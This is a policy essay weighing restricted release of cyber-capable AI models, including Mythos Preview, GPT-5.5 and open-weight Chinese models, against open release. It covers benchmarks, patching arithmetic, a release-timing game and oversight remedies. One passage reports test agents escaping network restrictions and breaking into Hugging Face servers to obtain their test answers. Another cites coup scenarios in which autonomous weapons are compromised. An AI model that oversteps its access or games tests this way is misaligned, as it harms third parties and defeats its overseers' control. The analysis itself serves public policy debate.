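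GPT-5.5 reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's by the end of April. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent on the expert exercises and Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent, and that GPT-5.5 completed the simulation The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed.

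The models started with access to each network, faced no human defenders or defensive software, and were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organization. The short exercises had also become too easy to distinguish the best models. Each of the six longest would take an expert at least eight hours, yet Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Epoch AI says early comparisons made the two models look equal partly because of this ceiling and partly because some people were judging an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

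ExploitBench, a harder test, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with their patches, and measures how far the model gets toward a complete exploit for each. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1 percent, well below Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent. These results call for some caution because Anthropic worked with the researchers who built ExploitBench, but CAISI ran the test itself. Mosk cites an academic test with 898 real flaws, in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

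ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location, so it measures the ability to exploit flaws better than the ability to find them. On CAISI's collection of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, 70.5 to 65.6, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. If GPT-5.5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos Preview but turns fewer of them into exploits, its arrival ended much of Anthropic's exclusive knowledge but left Anthropic better able to exploit the flaws both companies could find.

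A second closed model doesn't give the public much access to cyber capabilities. CAISI tested both models without the developers' outer safeguards, which stayed on for ordinary users of GPT-5.5. Two companies had these capabilities instead of one, and each still chose who could use them fully.

### When anyone can download a similar model

An open-weight model spreads the ability much further. Anyone can download its parameters, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it or see who is using it.

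AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI paired each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 on 70 short exercises. On a simulation called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because AISI has only a few simulations.

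Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced the first model to complete that attack. But an open model can evidently match a well-known result long before it can do the same work reliably. Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it wrote no complete exploits for the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best models averaged 20.

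Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test built on known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai published that score itself, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, and practice on similar tasks can raise a test score more than it raises ability on real software. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 only matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

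| Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 on AISI's short exercises | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview's first completion of The Last Ones, though less reliably | Under 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |

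If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of about January or February, which would mean it had not caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

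*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey with authors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the lag look shorter. It found that open-weight models needed only months to match the autonomy of the leading companies' systems in finding and confirming flaws in real software. Autonomy here means how much of the work a model does without a person. The survey doesn't contradict the test scores, because a model that works alone may still find fewer flaws than a better one, or only the easier ones.

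All these lags are measured from one release to another, so they understate the head start of Anthropic's partners, some of whom had Mythos Preview in March. The developer of an open-weight model is also, for a while, one of the few actors with access to it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access so they could search for flaws first.

### How much comes from the software around the model

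To search a program for flaws, a model needs other software to choose what it reads, run its tests and check the results. Riegler and colleagues argue that a government that restricts only the model misses much of what makes the system capable. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with a very small model that runs on a laptop. With all their supporting software, the system found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, the same model pointed to the right line for two flaws and could not trigger any of them.

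That gap is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because the supporting software accounted for nearly all of the result and the team had adjusted it to these nine flaws over five versions. They concede that the result may not apply to other programs, and that they can't tell whether a larger model would have closed the gap without the software. They don't claim that the software matters more than the model.

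AgentFlow is a better reason to expect rivals to catch up quickly. Its researchers used an automated process to keep improving the software around an open-weight model, then ran the system on a web browser. It found ten previously unknown flaws, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. On a different set of tasks, a single model solved between 20 and 80 percent, depending on the software around it. A rival may therefore be able to close some of the gap by improving that software, without training a better model.

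Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions gain time. They think this time does more to protect particular products against particular exploits than to slow the spread of the general ability, which a second company had within weeks. They also consider restriction necessary but not sufficient. A developer can't know before release how much others will get out of its model with better software, so holding the model back is a reasonable precaution.

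The June export controls show how hard it is for a government to judge how far ahead a model is. Anthropic believed the government imposed them because of a way around its safeguards that amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said these flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a workaround. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but there was no agreed test to settle the question.

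### What a few months are worth

Suppose a holder knows of 1,000 flaws and software makers fix 20 percent of the remaining ones each month. After *n* months, 1,000 × 0.8ⁿ are left. A rival model that finds every remaining flaw would find 328 if it arrives after five months and 69 if it arrives after twelve.

Those extra seven months protect the public from whoever uses the rival model, but they also let the holder keep knowing about flaws that others don't for longer. A rough measure of this advantage is the number of unfixed flaws the holder knows about at the start of each month, added up over the lead. For a five-month lead, that is 1,000 + 800 + 640 + 512 + 410, or about 3,362 "flaw-months". The table repeats the calculation for other rates of fixing.

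| Fixed each month | Left after 5 months | Left after 12 months | Flaw-months over 5 months | Flaw-months over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 774 | 540 | 4,524 | 9,193 |
| 10% | 590 | 282 | 4,095 | 7,176 |
| 20% | 328 | 69 | 3,362 | 4,656 |
| 40% | 78 | 2 | 2,306 | 2,495 |

If makers fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month, a twelve-month lead leaves a rival 79 percent fewer flaws to find than a five-month lead does, and the holder's flaw-months rise by 39 percent. If they fix 5 percent a month, the longer lead leaves the rival only 30 percent fewer flaws, while the holder's flaw-months double. A long lead is therefore a fairly good trade-off for the public when makers fix flaws quickly, but it mostly benefits the holder when they don't.

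Actual patching rates vary widely. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release, while open-source maintainers have recently patched about 2 percent a month of the backlog of flaws Anthropic has reported to them. At that rate, 904 of the 1,000 flaws would remain after five months and 785 after twelve, so delaying a rival from five months to twelve would do little for the people who run that software.

The calculation overstates the benefit of restriction by counting a flaw as gone once a patch exists, whether or not anyone has installed it, but understates it by assuming that a rival would find every flaw. The rate of fixing can also change, perhaps because rivals are catching up. After a run of critical disclosures in October, including some in PHP and GitLab, Lambert (2026) guessed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were going into patching, though he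 still expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Software makers who know that an open model is a few months away have a reason to patch quickly, and they might not hurry if they thought the restricted model would stay unique.

A closed rival model with its own list of approved users adds another holder of the knowledge, and perhaps another team of defenders, but doesn't help most criminals. An open-weight model comes much closer to ending the few holders' exclusive access, and it also lets attackers search for vulnerabilities that are still unfixed.

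### What could keep the lead going

A holder that keeps getting better models can stay ahead even if rivals match each one within months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with much stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security staff were there to respond, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

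Suppose the holder gets a new model every five months, and each finds 1,000 flaws that no earlier model could. Rivals catch up with each model just as its successor arrives. If software makers fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month, the holder always has between 328 and 1,000 unfixed flaws to itself, although each one stays exclusive for at most five months.

A lag of a few months leaves a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four to seven months behind the leader can complete tasks about 36 to 55 percent as long as the leader can.

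More computing power can also lengthen a lead. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. An actor with more computers could therefore get more from the same model and search more programs at once. AgentFlow's search of the browser used 192 graphics processors for a week, which is within reach of a government or a large company but not of most volunteers.

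Low prices reduce this advantage because a weaker model can partly make up for its failures with more attempts. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run on its simulated networks cost about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model. If Kimi K3's one success in ten reflects its true rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Failed attempts on a real network might alert a defender, but someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can fail any number of times without anyone noticing. More attempts don't help with tasks a model can't do at all, and Kimi K3's record on complete exploits suggests that those tasks still included some of the most dangerous work.

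Developers of open models could keep the knowledge in few hands longer by delaying their releases. In the example with 20 percent of flaws fixed each month, a two-week delay like Z.ai's would let the number of unfixed flaws fall from 328 at five months to about 293. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models, the effect would be far larger, and those companies would become long-term holders of the knowledge themselves.

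Access to private source code may give the most durable advantage. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer with access to the source code. Microsoft can search the source code of Windows, while most outsiders have only the finished program, and a better open-weight model wouldn't give them the source. This advantage mostly helps people who can patch the flaws. It becomes more worrying if an AI company or an agency can also read the code, or if someone steals it.

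Anyone with a good enough open-weight model can search open-source software on equal terms with Anthropic, so a holder will probably lose its exclusive knowledge of open-source flaws first. Many of those flaws will probably still be unfixed by then.

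## Whether restriction exchanges scattered misuse for concentrated power

A restricted model gives its holders a lead of some months, during which they know about flaws that most attackers can't find. People who favor restriction want to use those months to patch the flaws. Critics of restriction ask what else the holders might do with the knowledge, and who could stop them.

### The case for restriction

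The most common argument for restricting release is that a wide release would help attackers before defenders can patch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made this argument in April in *Claude Mythos #2*. He believed that Anthropic could find and exploit flaws in all of the world's major software, so it had to help fix the most important programs before anyone else gained the same ability. He thought every alternative to a limited release was far worse. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and wait for users to install it.

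Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favor defenders, who can search their own systems before attackers do. They thought restricting the tools would be counterproductive unless that changed. Scholars have debated for decades whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes them as leaning toward the view that attackers do.

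Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject after Glasswing began, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They pointed out that anyone has long been able to download tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match, and that defenders used them well. But they recalled that teenagers could take down leading shopping sites in the early years of the internet. They accepted that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that restriction might help in the short run. They therefore disagree with Mowshowitz mostly about how much a few months can achieve.

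Supporters of restriction also assume that the chosen holders will report the flaws they find. Anthropic said it gave priority to partners that would use the model to secure their systems, and expected them to pool what they learned. The assumption is most plausible for companies that make the software they search, and Mosk's finding that disclosures roughly doubled at such companies supports it. It is a poor assumption for an intelligence agency, which may keep flaws secret under government rules.

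The last part of the case is that someone can supervise a few holders but not millions of users. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this reasoning in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, though they reject the policy it supports. The export controls of June 2026 partly support this reasoning. The government lifted them after its researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards, and Riegler and colleagues report that it required the company, among other conditions, to look for security risks and report malicious activity. No government could impose such conditions on everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

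But even a single holder can be hard to supervise, including for its own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safeguards. According to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), the agents used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the answers to their test. A company that restricts a model to prevent zero-day attacks can evidently still cause one by accident. The government is also an awkward supervisor, because the NSA rates the models, helps decide who gets them and reportedly uses them for hacking.

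### Four objections about power

Critics of restriction make several different claims about what holders might do, and the evidence for each is different.

The best-supported claim is that the few actors with cyber-capable AI may keep the flaws they find secret so they can use them in attacks. The NSA kept the flaw behind its EternalBlue exploit secret for more than five years. It is not known whether the agency has done the same with flaws found by Mythos, but it has a motive to do so and, by most accounts, has access to the model.

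Holders may also favor some software makers over others, even without bad intent. Anthropic had to start with some companies, and those it chose could fix their flaws while others waited. There is no public evidence that any holder has deliberately favored a company, whether to hurt a competitor or to help a government conduct espionage.

A broader worry is that if only a few companies offer strong models, everyone else must accept their prices and rules and can lose access at short notice, as foreign users of Mythos 5 did in June. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that limiting who can have powerful AI would reduce competition and create single points of failure. They compared the risk to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. Searches for flaws carry a similar risk, because if every software maker relies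 on the same model, an attacker with a different one may find what they all missed.

In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments would have to keep expanding their control. Limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. To keep the ability from spreading, a government would eventually have to restrict open-weight models and license new releases. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly ask where supporters of restriction would stop. The history they recount suggests that such controls can also shrink, though. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read all private messages, but court rulings and later administrations undid those restrictions.

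The most alarming claim is that holders could use their knowledge against political opponents. A 2025 report from the research organization Forethought describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. One danger in the report is exclusive access, where only a few actors have AI that outperforms people at tasks such as persuasion, strategy and weapons development. Another is that once armed forces widely use fully autonomous weapons, someone with advanced cyber abilities could compromise enough of them at once to take control. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the report's argument to Anthropic's model.

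That route to a coup depends on weapons that armies don't yet use widely, and on breaking into some of the best-protected systems. A more ordinary abuse, such as an official reading a rival candidate's messages, might need only one unknown flaw in a common phone. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Mythos this way, but the victim might never find out, and an election might be over before anyone discovered it.

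Restriction is responsible for only part of this power. A developer always has its model before anyone else does, and could search for flaws in secret whether or not it planned a public release. Restriction prolongs the period when nobody outside the chosen group can find the same flaws. A public release would still leave some actors far stronger than others, since those with the most computers could search the most software.

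The benefit of restriction may also end sooner than its harms. Restriction delays misuse by outsiders only until a comparable model becomes widely available, while favoritism and dependence can last as long as the holder keeps producing better models.

### Whether the same model helps attackers more

Heldt and colleagues tested how well AI systems attack and repair the same software. They worried that models might have seen the answers to public tests, so they built five test environments with no published solutions. Four involved flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they made up.

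Seven AI systems attempted both roles, with a three-hour limit per task. Fixed programs, not AI judges, scored each attempt from 0 to 1. A repair had to stop the attack and leave the software working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scored higher in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair. The scores for the two roles use different criteria, so a gap of 0.2 doesn't measure how much stronger one side is. The researchers also chose software they knew well, so the three-to-two split could easily differ with other software.

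A separate test used 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, while the newer GPT-5.5, running with the same supporting software, succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. If other models also improve much more at attack than at repair, each wide release would favor attackers more than the one before. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, however, and a repair counted as a success if it stopped the known crash, which is a fairly lenient standard.

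A repair that stops one exploit can still leave the software open to others. The researchers looked at 524 intervals in which a defending system had stopped the first exploit and the software then stayed unchanged through further tests. In 92 of them, or about 18 percent, at least one other exploit worked. Some of these intervals involved unfinished patches, so the figure isn't a failure rate for finished ones.

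In another experiment, an attacking system could read each patch and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result is hard to interpret because the attacker also won if the patch broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one of those five, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in.

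These results support part of the case for restriction. Giving attackers and defenders the same model doesn't reliably help defenders, at least when the model has to write the patch alone. The results also suggest that a head start is worth less than it seems if defenders use it to produce faulty patches. In a sample of nonpublic repairs that a system reported as complete, 9 of 12 scored below full marks. A software maker that relied on those reports would have shipped some bad patches.

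Telling the systems where in the code to look raised their repair scores in three of the five environments. A finder who sends a precise report therefore helps AI defenders as well as human ones.

The results for individual systems give less support to restricting access. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored almost as well on attack as Anthropic's Opus 5, averaging 0.593 to Opus 5's 0.600. Withholding the strongest closed models would not have kept flaws like these from attackers.

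### When a delay is worthwhile

Landolt and colleagues treat the release of a model as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first and can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. Anyone without the new model still has the previous one. Landolt and one of his coauthors also worked on the study of attack and repair, so the two papers are not fully independent.

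The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws for 48 weeks, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then install the patch at a steady rate, and all of them have it after about nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backward from it. A better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

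Once the attacker has an exploit, it can use it every week. An attack costs the defender one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and half a unit if half of the users have. The defender's payoff is the negative of the total damage, minus a small cost for each step it takes. The company cares about the defender but also loses something by waiting:

company's payoff = defender's payoff − (weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay)

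The attacker benefits from having fewer steps. A step with probability *p* of succeeding each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the researchers estimated a weekly chance of 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or 7.1 weeks. The table shows the averages for a single flaw and ignores the attacker's option of copying from a patch.

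| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch released |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides move to the better model, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out about 1.5 weeks before the exploit. Many users will still be unprotected when the exploit arrives, so early access reduces the damage without preventing it.

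A delay is better than immediate release if the damage it prevents outweighs the loss from waiting. The company should extend the delay until another week would lose more than it saves. For two flaws, Landolt and colleagues found that the best delay was 24 weeks. Before subtracting the loss from waiting, this delay improved the defender's payoff by 3.48 units over immediate release. They assumed a loss of 0.05 units a week, or 1.2 units in total, which left a net gain of about 2.3. A 24-week delay would be worse than immediate release if the loss from waiting exceeded about 0.145 units a week. Withholding the model from everyone did worse because the defender didn't get the better model either.

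The 24-week figure is not a good guide to when Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview. With one flaw instead of two, the best delay was only 12 weeks. The researchers had no public data on what waiting costs a company, so they tried a range of values. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from test results and other published evidence. When the researchers varied those estimates, some delay was still best in 80 to 95 percent of trials, depending on which models they compared. The conclusion that some delay is best is therefore fairly robust to errors in the estimates, but varying them can't correct for anything the game leaves out.

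The game leaves out competition. Its company decides when the attacker gets a better model, but a real company can lose that control when a rival releases one. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, or about 17 to 30 weeks, so a company that planned on 24 weeks might have less time than that.

### A holder that also attacks

A holder that uses flaws for attack doesn't fit this game. The game's defender can work on a patch or do nothing, and it never gains by keeping a flaw secret, whereas the NSA would be both a defender and an attacker. The game's attacker is also a poor match, because it wants to cause as much damage as possible, while a spy usually wants to go unnoticed.

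A rough extension shows how retention could change the result. Suppose the holder keeps a share *s* of the flaws it finds and reports the rest, and the benefit of the 24-week delay shrinks in proportion. If the retained flaws harm nobody, the delay is worthwhile as long as 3.48 × (1 − *s*) is more than 1.2, so the holder can keep up to about 65 percent. If each retained flaw does as much harm as patching it would have prevented, the limit falls to about 33 percent. The exact percentages depend on the game's invented units, but delay can still be worthwhile when the holder keeps some flaws, and how many it can keep depends on what happens to them.

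The game also assumes that waiting never benefits the company. But Anthropic charged for restricted access, and an AI company may want the goodwill of a government that gets its models early. If a company gains more from exclusivity than it loses, it has a reason to delay release longer than the public needs. Landolt and colleagues accept that a company may not choose what is best for society, but they worry that the company will release too soon.

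Finally, the game has a single defender representing every software maker and user, so it can't model favoritism among them. The researchers suggest adding different kinds of defenders and competing AI companies in later work. To address the power objection, they would also need to add a holder with its own reasons to keep a flaw secret.

### What each remedy would fix

Five remedies come up often in this debate, and each answers some of the claims about power better than others.

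| Remedy | Keeping flaws for attack | Favoring some makers | Making others dependent | Use against opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure deadlines | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Outside audit of the backlog | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Ban on passing findings to attack units | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Wider access for defenders | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Publishing who has access | No | Yes | No | Partly |

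Disclosure deadlines are the most direct limit on how long a holder can keep a flaw secret. A 2008 study by Arora, Telang and Xu, which Landolt and colleagues summarize, found that the best deadline gives the software maker enough time to write a patch but not so much that the maker puts off the work. To stop holders from keeping flaws secret, a deadline would have to start when the holder confirms the flaw, not when the maker hears of it, and would also have to apply to government agencies.

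If a holder confirms flaws much faster than maintainers can patch them, a strict publication deadline would make most of the flaws public before a patch existed. Requiring the holder to tell the maker by a deadline, without automatic publication, would avoid most of this danger. But it would still overwhelm maintainers with reports, and it would remove the threat of publication that makes slow companies act.

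An outside audit could show whether a holder had left flaws off its list or reported them late to a competitor. The auditor would need the complete backlog, including when the holder confirmed each flaw and when it told the maker. Riegler and colleagues think the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do, often the company that builds the software around a model. By that reasoning, auditing only Anthropic would miss a security firm that runs Mythos inside its own search system and keeps its own list of flaws.

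Someone could hide a flaw from the auditor by leaving it out of the backlog. The auditor could make this riskier by comparing the backlog with a random sample of the model's sessions, but some customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. The audit would also create another group of people who know about unfixed flaws. That risk is manageable if the auditor sees the dates and product names for every flaw but the technical details for only a few.

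A ban on passing findings to attack units would keep reports that companies submit for defense, for instance to Gold Eagle, from being used for hacking. To protect political opponents, the ban would also have to cover domestic police and political staff, who could still use the reports if it named only military hackers.

The ban does little if the attack unit has its own model. An NSA hacker who can't read a report about a flaw in an email program can ask the model to search the same program, and may find the same flaw without breaking the rule. The ban would matter most for flaws that a company found using its private source code, which the attack unit would lack. Keeping attack units from finding the other flaws would mean denying them the model altogether, which no government with a serious intelligence service is likely to accept.

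Giving more defenders access answers the claim that holders favor certain companies. It also makes keeping flaws secret riskier, because more people are looking for them. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. These defenses would help no matter which model an attacker used. But defenders would still depend on the developer's terms for access, so wider access only partly answers the concern about dependence.

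Cost may be a harder problem than leaks, the usual objection to giving more users access. Defenders can be offered scans without the model, which avoids much of the risk of leaks. But Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, raises the possibility that defenders won't be able to afford to run AI on everything they need to protect, while attackers can pick their targets. Suppose a hospital uses 200 programs and a thorough search of each costs $20,000, roughly what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. Searching them all would cost the hospital $4 million, while an attacker could search just one for $20,000. Hospitals that use the same programs can greatly reduce the cost by sharing the results of a single search. Software customized for one hospital would still need its own search, and somebody has to pay for the patches in either case.

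Publishing who has access would let outsiders see whether a holder had favored its customers, or whether a government had favored its political allies. A list of names and starting dates would be enough, and it would not reveal anything about any flaw. It would also help a software maker find out that a competitor had spent months searching for flaws with the model.

A complete list of the organizations with access would also help attackers. The people who got into Mythos Preview on launch day got in partly through a contractor, and others could use the list to choose which organizations' contractors to approach. Anthropic had named its launch partners, so it evidently thought the risk acceptable for large technology companies, but a small water utility is easier to break into. Anthropic could name the large organizations immediately and the vulnerable ones after a delay, and give legislators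 the full list in the meantime. Even then, a software maker that learned Anthropic had left it out would have to ask Anthropic for access.
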